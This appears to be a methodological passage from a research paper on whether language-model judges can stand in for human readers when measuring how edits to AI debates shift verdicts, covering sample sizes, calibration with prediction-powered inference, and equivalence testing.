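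Liu and colleagues found a shift of 8.6 percentage points. If readers split evenly on the original debate and editing one side produces the same shift, 50% of those who read the original and 58.6% of those who read the edited version would favor a given side. A study that gives each version to a separate group would need about 520 readers per group to detect this difference.

In a better design, one group reads a debate with the first side edited, and the other reads one with the second side edited. If the edit helps both sides equally, 58.6% of the first group and 41.4% of the second will choose the first side. This doubles the difference to 17.2 points, so each group needs only about 130 readers.

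| Verdict shift to detect | Readers per group, original against edited | Readers per group, each side edited in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 170 | 40 |
| 8.6 points | 520 | 130 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 390 |
| 3 points | 4,350 | 1,090 |

At the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid each reader, the second design would cost about $1,200 for an 8.6-point shift, compared with about $4,700 for the first. But it measures only the average of two shifts. An edit that moves verdicts by 17 points when it helps one side and not at all when it helps the other would give the same result as an edit that moves them by 8.6 points whichever side it helps. Telling these cases apart still requires an unedited group.

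Liu and colleagues edited both sides and had 148 and 149 readers in the two edited groups, which was enough to detect the pooled effect. Each style had only about 37 readers per side. If the true shift for a style was 8.6 points, the study had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. No single style had a significant effect, which is unsurprising with so few readers and is not evidence that any style is harmless. Comparing styles with each other would require even more readers. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, and confirming a four-point difference between two styles would take roughly 4,800 readers.

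Using the models' shift to plan the human study would have made the study far too small. The six models moved towards the edited side by 25 points on average. If researchers had expected the same shift in people, the formula would have given a sample of about 12 readers per group. With a true shift of 8.6 points, a study of that size has only about a 13% chance of a significant result.

Overestimating the shift makes the human study too small, because the required number of readers is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. If the models overestimate it by a factor of two or three, as they did in the experiments that Cui and colleagues repeated, a study planned from them will have between a quarter and a ninth of the readers it needs. The few significant results it produces will also be exaggerated. Suppose a pilot predicts a 20-point shift, and the researchers compare 90 readers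 of the original with 90 readers of the edited version. An estimate would have to be at least about 14.5 points to be significant, even if the true shift is 8.6.

It is safer to plan the study around the smallest shift worth knowing about than around the size the model predicts. Dividing the prediction by two or three does not reliably correct it, because that factor is an average and may differ for debates. An edit that wins only a few more verdicts in every hundred could still help a debater in training, so the lower rows of the table may be the relevant ones.

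Extra readers also can't make up for a lack of stories. If the true effect of an edit varied from story to story with a standard deviation of six points, using only four stories would add a standard error of 6/√4 = 3 points, no matter how many people read each one. Liu and colleagues reported an interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2.9 points from the readers alone. The combined standard error would be 4.2 points, widening the interval to roughly 0 to 17. The narrower interval is appropriate for these four stories, but a claim about detective stories in general requires a larger sample of stories.

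### Fixing the plan before people read the debates

Once researchers have chosen the edits, they should publish their plan. A pilot makes this more important because it gives them many chances to change the edits, the models and the measure until something works. A pilot is meant to allow such changes, and they do no harm if they stop before the first human verdict. The plan should include the final texts, the rule used to select them, the main outcome, and the criteria for excluding readers.

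Liu and colleagues registered a plan and listed their departures from it. They planned to exclude readers who failed a comprehension or attention check, but didn't specify either check. They excluded 31 of 400 readers, 29 of them for reading faster than 400 words a minute. The speed rule is reasonable, but it wasn't in the plan, and a rule chosen after seeing the data can change a result. Rerunning the analysis with the readers it excluded would show whether it did.

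They had also planned to release the study to 20 people first and then to the remaining 380, but instead paused after 20, 80 and 160 people to catch problems with the data. Such pauses help researchers find a broken questionnaire, but they become a problem if researchers use the verdicts so far to decide whether to continue, since each look is another chance to stop on a lucky result.

The change most relevant to using model judges is that Liu and colleagues dropped from the paper a hypothesis that people and models would differ. They had collected the data needed to test it but did not analyse them.

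### What people did

The published figures allow a simple version of that comparison. The table gives the share of verdicts for the first speaker.

| Debate | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side edited | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| First speaker's side edited | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Second speaker's side edited | 49.7% | 14.6% |

The average shift towards the edited side is half the difference between the last two rows, or 8.6 points for people and 25 for the models. This ratio of about three is similar to the one Cui and colleagues found, but it doesn't fairly measure how much more sensitive the models are. The selection rule removed every debate in which a model moved away from the edited side, so the models' shift could only be positive. People's verdicts weren't used in the selection, so their shift could have gone either way. A fair comparison would need new verdicts from models that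 weren't used to choose the debates.

People and models also differed on the unedited debates. Seven in ten people chose the first speaker, while the models chose the second speaker in 15 of their 24 verdicts. Compared with people's verdicts on the unedited debates, editing the second speaker's side moved people 21 points in the expected direction, and editing the first speaker's side moved them 4 points in the opposite direction. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 13 points, because only 72 people read an unedited debate. The edits may have helped mainly when they worked against the first speaker's lead, but the study is too small to be sure.

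Speaking order seemed to matter more than any edit. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the unedited debates, these rates were 75% and 32%. People also chose the edited side 67% of the time when it spoke first, and 50% of the time when it spoke second.

Liu and colleagues attribute these gaps to speaking order. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the correct side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the two where it spoke second. But they never reversed the order within a story, so the first two stories may just have been easier. A new study should show every debate in both orders, which would separate these explanations without requiring more readers.

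After the verdict, participants said whether either side had argued in a biased way. They reported bias in 55% of the edited debates and 49% of the unedited ones, so they could barely tell them apart. Only 30% correctly named the edited side. Those who did were less likely to have chosen it, by 48% to 63%, which may mean that noticing the edit protected them. But people may also call a side biased because they have already decided against it. Either way, asking a few people which edits seem manipulative would be a poor replacement for measuring their verdicts.

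### Whether the selection helped

Liu and colleagues justified leaving out the comparison with models partly by noting that their selected edits had moved people in the same direction. The edits did so on average, but this doesn't show that the models were useful for choosing them. Every edited debate that people read had passed the selection, so the study can't compare selected edits with unselected ones. The styles were designed to exploit human biases, and the edits might have moved people by 8.6 points without any selection. They might even have moved people more, if the selection rule rejected edits that work on people but not on models.

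The missing group would have been easy to create. A researcher can keep the first draft of every edited debate, whatever the models' verdicts, and randomly assign some readers to these drafts and others to the selected versions. Recruiting enough readers is harder. If selection doubled the shift from 4.3 to 8.6 points, the study would need about 4,200 readers, and $19,000 in base pay, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

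A cheaper test uses the existing data. If the models' reactions predict people's reactions, the 26 debates that moved two or more models should have moved people further than the 38 that moved only one. But with 297 readers across all these debates, the comparison could reliably detect only a very large gap, of about 17 points.

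## Combining many model verdicts with a few human ones

In a pilot, researchers set the models' verdicts aside once people start judging, but those verdicts may still be useful. If people have judged 40 edits, and a model has judged the same 40 and 400 more, the model's verdicts on the additional 400 might help estimate how much such edits change people's verdicts on average.

Replacement, which Hullman and colleagues call "validate-then-simulate", would use the model's verdicts on the 400 edits unchanged. Calibration would first correct those verdicts, using the paired human and model verdicts on the 40 edits.

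### What each approach assumes

Validate-then-simulate depends on two conditions, which Hullman and colleagues take from an econometric analysis by Ludwig and colleagues. The first is that the model did not train on any of the texts it might have to judge. A model that has memorized how people responded to a text will match human responses more closely on that text than on a new one. Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers can usually be sure the condition holds only if they write new debates after the model's training has ended.

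The second condition is that the model's errors do not distort what is being measured. For a verdict shift, the errors on the original and edited debates must cancel when one verdict is subtracted from the other, and even small errors may not cancel. Suppose a model understates support for one side by 3 points before an edit and overstates it by 3 points afterwards. Its average error is zero, but it overstates the shift by 6 points, so a true shift of 6 points would appear as 12. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet an analysis using its labels was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

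To check the second condition on new edits, researchers would need the human verdicts they hoped to avoid collecting. Agreement on earlier edits can't establish that the condition holds for new ones, because success on some tasks is not sufficient evidence of success on related ones, as *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) argues.

Yang (2026) is more optimistic in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed. Yang argues that a well-calibrated model can predict average human responses with as little squared error as any method could achieve. But the proof allows for a gap between the model's average and the human one, and for a given class of models this gap does not shrink with more training data. The claim therefore holds only where the gap is close to zero, and establishing that again requires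 human data. Yang also excludes safety-critical applications and experiments unlike anything in the training data. A study of edits to AI debates could fall under both exclusions.

Calibration works even if the model predicts human verdicts badly, but it requires the paired edits and the further edits to come from the same population. The model must also not have learned from the human verdicts in the paired set, and there must be enough pairs to estimate the correction.

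### The corrected estimate

Let H be the average human shift on the n paired edits. Let M₁ be the model's average shift on those same edits, and M₂ its average on the N further edits that people have not judged. The corrected estimate of the average human shift is

H + w × (M₂ − M₁),

where w is a weight that the researchers choose.

The difference M₂ − M₁ indicates whether the paired edits were typical. If they shifted the model's verdicts more than the further edits did, they may also have shifted people's verdicts more than usual, so the formula lowers the human average by an amount that depends on the weight.

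Choosing the paired set at random keeps the estimate unbiased. When every edit has the same chance of going to people, M₁ and M₂ have the same expected value however the model behaves, even if it triples every shift or reacts in the opposite direction from people. The estimate therefore has the same expected value as H, which is the true human average. Any single estimate can still miss that average, because the result holds only on average over many random draws.

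Choosing the edits at random matters because the model can't correct for a difference it doesn't react to. Suppose the researchers instead give people the 40 edits that look most persuasive, and the model reacts to these no more than to the rest. M₂ − M₁ is then zero, so the human average stays inflated. Similarly, the debates that Liu and colleagues showed to people could not serve as a paired set for the drafts that failed the selection, because those drafts had no chance of reaching a reader.

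Cases do not need equal chances of being selected for human judging, as long as the researchers know each chance and none is zero. Design-based supervised learning, a related method that Hullman and colleagues describe, weights each human-judged case by the inverse of its chance of selection. One human study can then both follow up a pilot and provide the paired set. In the earlier example, the models flagged 48 of 200 edits. Researchers could test all 48 along with a random 30 of the other 152, and count each of those 30 about five times. Without this weighting, the estimated share of edits that change people's verdicts would be about 17%, although the share in the full list is only 10%.

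Researchers should also choose the model and tune its prompt using edits outside the paired set. If they adjusted the prompt until the model's shifts matched the human ones on the 40 paired edits, M₁ would equal H, and with w = 1 the formula would return M₂, the model's uncorrected average.

### The best weight

Let σ_H be the standard deviation of the human shifts from one edit to another, σ_M that of the model's shifts, and ρ the correlation between the two. The variance of the corrected estimate is

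σ_H²/n − 2wρσ_Hσ_M/n + w²σ_M²(1/n + 1/N).

The first term is the variance from using people alone. The second is what the model's information saves, and the third is the noise that the model's averages add. The variance is smallest when

w = ρ(σ_H/σ_M) / (1 + n/N).

With this weight, the variance becomes

σ_H² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + N)].

With correlation ρ, the model's shifts predict a share ρ² of the human variation and leave 1 − ρ² unpredicted. Every edit helps to average out the predicted part, even if only the model has judged it, but only edits that people have judged help to average out the rest.

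*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the modern form of this method, with w fixed at 1. The method combines a small set of trusted measurements with many machine predictions, for instance in research on proteins or galaxies, without assuming anything about the accuracy of the predictions. Its estimate of an average is a version of the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used when they had extra information about the people they had not interviewed. A later version, PPI++, added the adjustable weight.

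Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, applied the method to experiments on people. They treat human responses as the gold standard and model predictions as observations that may or may not be informative. They also derive the effective sample size, the number of human responses that would give the same precision without the model. Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, have since adapted the approach to randomized experiments in which all units have predictions but only some have human outcomes.

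### An example with 440 edits

Suppose researchers write 440 edits and choose 40 at random for people to judge. A model judges all 440. On the 40 edits judged by both, human verdicts shift by 6 points on average and the model's by 13. On the other 400, the model's verdicts shift by 12 on average. The shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points for people and 12 for the model, and the correlation between them is 0.5.

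The best weight is 0.5 × (10/12) / (1 + 40/400), or about 0.38, which gives an estimate of 6 + 0.38 × (12 − 13) = 5.6 points.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, 40 edits | 6.0 | 1.58 | 2.9 to 9.1 |
| Model alone, 400 edits | 12.0 | 0.60 | 10.8 to 13.2 |
| Combined, w = 1 | 5.0 | 1.86 | 1.4 to 8.6 |
| Combined, w = 0.38 | 5.6 | 1.39 | 2.9 to 8.3 |

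Using the model alone gives the narrowest interval, but it estimates the model's shifts, which are about twice as large as people's. Combining model and human verdicts with w = 1 removes this bias but gives a less precise estimate than human verdicts alone. This is because the model's shifts vary more than people's and are only moderately correlated with them, so using them at full weight adds more noise than it removes. Any weight between zero and twice the best weight, which here is 0.76, gives a more precise estimate than human verdicts alone.

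With the best weight, the standard error falls from 1.58 to 1.39. Without the model, the researchers would have to test about 52 edits on people instead of 40 to reach that precision, so the 400 extra edits save them about 12 human tests.

More model verdicts would hardly help. The variance of the best estimate is

100 × (0.75/40 + 0.25/440) = 1.88 + 0.06.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from human variation that the model's shifts don't predict. Raising the number of further edits from 400 to 4,000 would increase the effective number of human-tested edits only from 52 to 53.

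The size of the saving depends mostly on the correlation.

| Correlation between shifts | Effective number of edits, 400 further edits | Effective number, unlimited further edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 53 |
| 0.7 | 72 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 152 | 211 |

Researchers have to estimate the correlation from the paired set, and 40 pairs give only a rough estimate. An observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value between about 0.22 and 0.70, so the effective number of edits could be as low as 42 or as high as 72. Error in the weight matters less, because an estimate from 40 pairs will typically be off by about 0.1, which increases the variance by only about 2%. Using the same pairs to choose the weight and to make the correction also introduces a slight bias, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

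Gains in real studies of human behaviour have been small. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas and raised the effective sample size to 11,275 at most. In the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Another team applied the method to two large social surveys with 100 human responses and gained up to 14%. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), the documentation for a software package for such analyses, describes the possible increase in precision as substantial, but the gains in these two applications fell well short of that.

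A researcher planning a study also has to decide how many edits to give to the model alone. Broska and colleagues provide a power analysis for this kind of choice. In the present setting, if testing an edit on people costs c₁ and writing it and running the model costs c₂, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to have

√[ρ²c₁ / ((1 − ρ²)c₂)]

edits in total for each one that people judge. At $4.50 per reader, 100 readers for each version of a debate cost $900 per edit. If writing an edit, checking it and running the model costs $10, a correlation of 0.5 gives a ratio of about 5.5. The 11 edits per human-tested edit in the example would be more than the researchers needed.

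### A correlation between shifts

The correlation in these formulas is between the human and model shifts on the same edit. Researchers who use the correlation between verdicts instead can greatly overestimate the savings.

Debates differ in how lopsided they are, and a model may track these differences well. Suppose the share of verdicts for the first speaker varies across the original debates with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the model matches the human share in every one. After the edits, the human shares move by amounts with a standard deviation of 10 points and the model's by amounts with a standard deviation of 12, but the two sets of movements are unrelated. The correlation between human and model verdicts on the edited debates is

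25² / √[(25² + 10²)(25² + 12²)] = 0.84.

A researcher who put 0.84 into the formula would expect 40 human-tested edits to be worth about 110, but they are worth only 40 because the correlation between shifts is zero.

Having too few readers per edit also weakens the correlation, because some of the variation in measured human shifts is chance, which no model can predict. If readers split about evenly and m people read each version of a debate, chance adds a variance of about 5,000/m to the measured shift, in squared percentage points. With 100 readers per version that is 50, half the variance of 100 in the example.

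The next table uses the example's standard deviation of 10 and correlation of 0.5 as if they were the values the researchers would find with unlimited readers.

| Readers per version | Measured correlation | Standard error, people alone | Standard error with the model | Effective number of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 1.58 | 1.39 | 52 |
| 500 | 0.48 | 1.66 | 1.48 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 1.94 | 1.78 | 47 |
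| 20 | 0.27 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 43 |

The model's shifts contain chance variation too, but this is cheap to reduce by running each version many times under different prompts and orders.

Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to estimate the model's bias would do just as well using the human data alone. In this example, they often would. Testing 40 edits with 100 readers per version takes 8,000 readers and, with the model's help, estimates the average shift with a standard error of 1.78. The same 8,000 readers could judge 400 edits, with ten readers per version. Each edit's shift would be very uncertain, but the average would have a standard error of √[(100 + 500)/400] = 1.22 without any model. If the aim is to estimate an average shift, and the edits already exist, it is better to start by spreading the readers over more edits.

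Calibration is more useful when each additional edit requires a lot of human work regardless of how many people read it, such as when specialists have to check that the edit preserves the meaning or live debaters have to respond to it. It also helps when a human study is finished and the researchers can write more edits of the same sort but can't recruit more readers. They must then be able to argue that the new edits come from the same population as the old ones, since they can no longer choose the paired set at random.

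The population includes debates as well as edits. If all 440 edits are to the same four debates, a random sample of 40 edits supports conclusions only about edits to those four debates. Generalizing to other debates requires sampling debates too, and having people judge some from each part of that sample.

### Correcting each kind of edit separately

Using a single weight for all edits works poorly if the model's verdicts track people's on one kind of edit but not on another. For example, arguments with fake citations added won a larger share of verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo but a smaller share from the 2026 judges, so at least one of these models must react differently from people on average.

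Suppose half the edits are technical rewordings and half are fake citations, with 20 of each in the paired set and 200 of each among the further edits. The model's shifts correlate with people's at 0.6 on the rewordings and −0.6 on the citations, while the averages and standard deviations are the same for both kinds. If the researchers use one weight for all the edits, the two correlations cancel out, the best weight is zero, and the model contributes nothing. If they correct each kind separately, the weight is about 0.45 for rewordings and −0.45 for citations. Each set of 20 human-tested edits is then worth about 30, so the paired set is worth 59 edits instead of 40. A negative correlation is as useful as a positive one of the same size, provided the researchers know which kind of edit has which.

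To estimate the overall average, researchers multiply the corrected estimate for each kind of edit by that kind's share of all the edits and add the results. The separate estimates are often more useful because they show which kinds of edit sway people.

It can also be better to ignore the model on some kinds of edit. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) offers a proof that using predictions only where they are informative can give more precise results than using them everywhere. In the example with 40 rewordings and citations, researchers who did not trust the citation results could set the model's weight to zero for citations and still benefit from the model on the rewordings.

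Dividing the pairs into more kinds leaves fewer pairs for each. With 20 pairs, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.8. If researchers divided the 40 pairs among eight kinds, they would have five of each, and the range would be −0.6 to 0.97, so they would not know whether the weight should be positive or negative. Using a few broad kinds, fixed before the study, is safer than using many narrow ones.

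Researchers can also predict the model's error on each edit from features such as the edit's length, tone and topic, then subtract the predicted error from the model's shift. Hullman and colleagues call this plug-in bias correction. It can capture gradual differences that sorting edits into separate kinds would miss, but it is only as accurate as the predicted errors. With few pairs and many features, the prediction will fit chance patterns in the paired set. Researchers can limit this by fitting the correction on one part of the set and applying it to another.

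None of these methods works for a kind of edit that people have never judged. Suppose the paired set contains only technical rewordings and emotional rewrites, and the model's shifts on both are about twice as large as people's. If the model then shifts by −14 points on fake citations, the researchers would halve that to −7, which suggests that fake citations backfire. But people might move 10 points towards the side with the citations, and the researchers could not detect this mistake from the paired set. For the citations, they are using validate-then-simulate again, and they could justify this only with human evidence such as an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. A debater trained to win against the model judge could cause the same problem by producing arguments unlike any in the paired set.

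A new group of readers also requires new human data, or at least an adjustment. Hullman and colleagues describe an adjustment for when the people in the paired set differ from the target population. It reweights the human responses and models the outcome, and it remains valid if either step is correct. A change of model is easier to handle because the human verdicts are still usable. The researchers can run the new model on all 440 edits and recalculate M₁, M₂ and the weight.

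### Whether savings can exceed a factor of two

The effective number of edits in the example can't rise above 40/(1 − ρ²), no matter how many edits the model judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a stronger result for the evaluation of AI systems. In their setting, a system passes or fails each question. Human experts or other trusted labels determine the true score, and a model judge provides a substitute pass-or-fail score. They showed that no unbiased method using a random sample of true scores can multiply the effective sample size by more than 1/(1 − ρ²).

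They then showed that if the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system passes, ρ² is at most one half, so a model judge can at best double the value of the human labels.

Agreement alone is a poor guide to how much a judge reduces the number of human verdicts needed. Suppose the evaluated system passes 90% of the questions. A judge that always answers "pass" agrees with the true scores 90% of the time but provides no information. A judge that catches every failure and wrongly fails an equal number of passing answers also has 90% agreement, but its correlation with the true scores is about 0.67, which multiplies the effective sample size by 1.8. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any agreement rate from 50% up to just below 100%, there are cases where the judge does not reduce the number of human verdicts needed, even if its average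 score is exactly right.

They also calculated the best possible savings on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 replaced expert judges in comparisons of chatbot answers, the factor came close to two for some systems but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of pass-or-fail scores increased the savings. The factor then slightly exceeded two for a system only a little weaker than its judge, but stayed below two for a system stronger than its judge. These judges were all released in 2024 or earlier, and a more capable judge could save more on the same systems.

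The factor-of-two limit does not directly apply to an average verdict shift, because a shift is measured in percentage points rather than as a pass or fail, and there is no evaluated system whose success rate could be compared with the judge's agreement. The proof therefore allows the correlation ρ between human and model shifts to exceed 0.71, the value at which the effective number of edits could double. But the corrected estimate can still increase that number by at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), and the gains of 13% and 14% in studies of human behaviour suggest that doubling is far off.

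The limit can apply when researchers want to know what share of edits change people's majority verdict, because each edit then has a yes-or-no outcome. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 edits changed people's verdict, so a model whose verdict never changed would agree with people on 80 edits. Model B agreed on only 68, so the limit applies to it. Its verdict also changed on 20 edits, but its results have no correlation with people's and can't reduce the number of human-tested edits needed. Model A agreed on 92 edits, so it can exceed the limit. Its results have a correlation of 0.75 with people's and could multiply the effective number of human-tested edits by up to 2.3.

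The rarer the edits that change people's verdicts, the more often a model must agree with people before it could more than double the value of the human data. If only 5 edits in 100 change people's verdicts, the model must agree with people on more than 95 of the 100.

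## Testing whether human judges can be dropped

Calibration requires people to judge some of the edits in every study. To stop recruiting people, researchers have to show that the model's uncorrected shifts are close enough to human ones. They have to specify the readers, the kind of edit, the type of debate and the largest difference they will accept, because a model can match one group of people on one kind of edit and fail elsewhere. For example, they might claim that the model's average verdict shift is within 3 percentage points of the human one for English speakers recruited online, when the edits are technical rewordings of one side in debates about detective stories.

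The 3 points are the margin, which researchers should choose based on the intended use before they see any results. If a developer would reject a training method over a 5-point shift, a margin of 5 is too wide, because a model judge could show no shift and still pass when people's verdicts shifted by almost 5 points.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose 50 people read a debate, another 50 read an edited version, and the verdicts shift by 12 points, while a model's verdicts don't shift at all. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between people and the model runs from about −8 to 32 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a gap of 30 points. This kind of test favours careless studies, because having fewer participants widens the interval and makes it easier to find "no difference".

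An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the human and model shifts differ by at least the margin, and the model passes only if the data rule this out. The standard method uses two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the human shift could exceed the model's by 3 points or more, and the other tests whether it could fall short by 3 points or more. Researchers must reject both possibilities at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −3 and 3. In the example, this interval runs from about −4 to 28, so the model fails.

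### How many people the test takes

Assume that verdicts are near 50%, that the model's shift is known exactly, and that it really does equal the human shift. To have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of δ, a study needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.5 / δ²

people for each version of the debate. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each one-sided test. The 1.282 is there because the estimate can miss on either side, so the 20% risk of failure splits into 10% above and 10% below. With δ = 0.03, n is about 4,760.

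| Margin or shift | People per group to show agreement within the margin | The same, if the model is off by 1 point | People per group to detect a human shift of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 430 | 450 | 380 |
| 5 points | 1,710 | 2,020 | 1,560 |
| 3 points | 4,760 | 7,740 | 4,350 |
| 2 points | 10,700 | 30,900 | 9,790 |

Validating the model with two groups of 4,760 people would cost about $43,000 at the rate that Liu and colleagues paid. The human study that the model was supposed to replace might need only 520 people per group, or about $4,700, to detect a shift of 8.6 points. Because the validation is itself a human study, it would also measure the human shift to within about 2 points either way, and the researchers would no longer need the model's estimate.

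Validating a model on a single edit is therefore pointless. A more useful test spreads the readers over many edits of one kind and compares the average human and model shifts, but differences between edits then add uncertainty. The figures in the earlier example with 440 edits imply that the gap between human and model shifts had a standard deviation of about 11 points across edits. With that much variation, showing that the averages agree within 3 points would take at least 118 edits, even with unlimited readers. A model that passed could still be off by more than 11 points on about a third of the edits. Agreement on the average therefore supports claims about a kind of edit, but does not justify using the model to decide which particular edits are harmful.

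### How a judge that never moves can pass

An equivalence test has a weakness when people barely react to an edit. If the human shift is 1 point and the margin is 3, a judge that ignores the text altogether will pass, because its shift of 0 is within the margin.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, give a way to check for this before running any model. Let b be the estimated human effect and SE its standard error. A prediction of zero passes whenever

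|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ.

GPT-4 was used to predict the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the human effects at 0.81 across 156 comparisons, and passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations on 58 of them. A constant prediction of zero would also have passed 42 of those 58. The evidence that GPT-4 had predicted anything came from the other 16, which a prediction of zero would have failed, because a model with the same random noise but no reaction to the treatments would have produced only 1.6 such passes on average.

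The human study also limits how small the margin can be. However often researchers run the model, an independent comparison can't pass with a margin below 1.645 times the human result's standard error. Liu and colleagues' result has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so no model could show agreement with it to within less than 4.7 points. With a margin above 13.3 points, a model whose verdicts never change would pass. Only margins between these two values could distinguish a responsive model from an unresponsive one, and even then a model may pass by luck. In one example from Shao and colleagues, noise alone would let an unresponsive model pass in 43% of runs, even though a prediction of zero fails.

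A judge that doubles every human shift in verdict is exactly as far from the human results as a judge whose verdicts never shift. This is a practical concern because the models that Cui and colleagues tested exaggerated human effects by a factor of two to three.

Validation should therefore include edits that shift people's verdicts by clearly more than the equivalence margin, and a separate test of whether the model's verdicts move in the right direction. Shao and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Claude Sonnet 5.5, using two published experiments that told people how many others supported action on climate change. The model passed the equivalence test on three of four measures of what people intended to do, but a prediction of no effect would have passed all four. It also passed a test of direction. Yet its answers about what others think changed much less than people's did, by 0.065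 standard deviations compared with 0.351. Shao and colleagues singled out this result after seeing the data, so it needs repeating.

### A rule for admitting model estimates

Yang proposes a rule for deciding when to accept a model's estimates of average human responses. Researchers first collect at least 500 paired responses from people and the model, with at least 50 for each version of the materials. At least 100 people also check that each prompt conveys the version it is supposed to. From these data the researchers estimate the model's bias b, which includes an allowance for misread prompts, and the ratio λ of the model's variance to the human variance. They give up on the model if b is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest Δ, if λ is above 10, or if people misidentify more than 5% of the prompts. Otherwise they collect

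h × λ / (1 − b/Δ)²

model responses per version, where h is the number of people an ordinary study would need. Finally, they run an equivalence test against human data, and reject the model's estimate if it fails.

The decision to drop human judges depends mostly on the final test, because the earlier checks are lenient. They average a model's bias across versions of an argument, so opposite errors before and after an edit cancel out, and a model can pass even if it misjudges how the edit shifts verdicts. Collecting more responses from that model would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

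Yang's examples understate the sample size the final test needs. In one, Yang treats 100 people and 123 model responses per version as enough to establish agreement within 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, with p < 0.01. But with the variances given, the standard error of the difference between the human and model effects is about 0.039, so the p-value would have been about 0.3 even if the two effects had come out identical. Yang suggests a typical margin of 0.01 for such scales, which would require about 43,000 people per group for debate verdicts near 50%.

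Another example compares a human study of 2,000 people, which costs $16,000, with a model-assisted study that costs about $4,000. The $4,000 covers the 500 calibration responses and the model. But the protocol's final step also requires the human responses of an ordinary study, which brings the total to about $20,000, more than the study would cost without the model.

Yang rules out using a model, even one that passes, for safety-critical experiments, novel experiments, qualitative research, and research into why people behave as they do. A model that passed could therefore be used to estimate how much jargon shifts verdicts, but not to determine whether readers trusted the jargon or failed to understand it.

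### Matching verdicts with fewer people

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a much cheaper test for models that label data. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The researchers then leave out one person at a time and measure, on each item, how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining people. They count how often the model agrees at least as well as the person, and how often the person agrees at least as well as the model. The model beats the person if its rate, plus an allowance for its lower cost, is significantly higher than the person's. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers and 20 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

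At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot conversations. Of the ten tasks, this is the most similar to judging a debate. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might pass.

The original test needs the same people to label every item, but studies like Liu and colleagues' give each person only one debate. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement within the all-human panel to agreement within the mixed panel. By default, the model passes if the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, the model passed in 35% of combinations, or 47% when each model used its best prompt.

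Both tests reward a model for predicting what most people say about each item, which can conflict with matching how far an edit shifts people's answers. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority answer. Suppose 70% of readers choose Alaska in the original holiday debate and 55% choose it after an edit. The ideal judge chooses Alaska both times, so it shows no shift even though the human share fell by 15 points. If the human share instead falls from 52% to 48%, the judge switches from Alaska to Bali and shows a shift of 100 points when the human shift was only 4.

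The tests are also one-sided. Omar and colleagues deliberately accept a model that agrees with the panel better than a typical person does. That suits someone who wants clean labels, but a judge that is steadier than people is a poor substitute for them in a study of how edits mislead people.

The procedure is hard to adapt to shifts because a person who has judged one version can't judge the other afresh. Researchers could instead treat groups of readers as the annotators, exclude one group, and check whether the model's shift is closer than that group's to the shift of the other groups. But with 100 readers per version, chance alone moves a group's shift by about 7 points. A model whose verdicts never changed between versions would then beat the typical group whenever the true shift was below about 5 points. Larger groups would fix this, but the test would no longer be cheap.

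### The objection that validation defeats its purpose

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that this difficulty is general. If a model gives a surprising answer to a new moral scenario for which no human data exist, people might judge the scenario the same way, or the model might have reacted to something in the text that people would ignore. Nobody can tell which without asking people. An unsurprising answer gives some reassurance, but Harding and colleagues point out that many things provide weak evidence without counting as experimental data.

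The objection applies well to studies of debate edits. The most valuable result of such a study would be that a harmless-looking edit shifts verdicts, and researchers would not accept that result from a model alone. Sample sizes also support the objection, since showing that a model agrees with human judges on one shift takes more people than measuring the shift directly.

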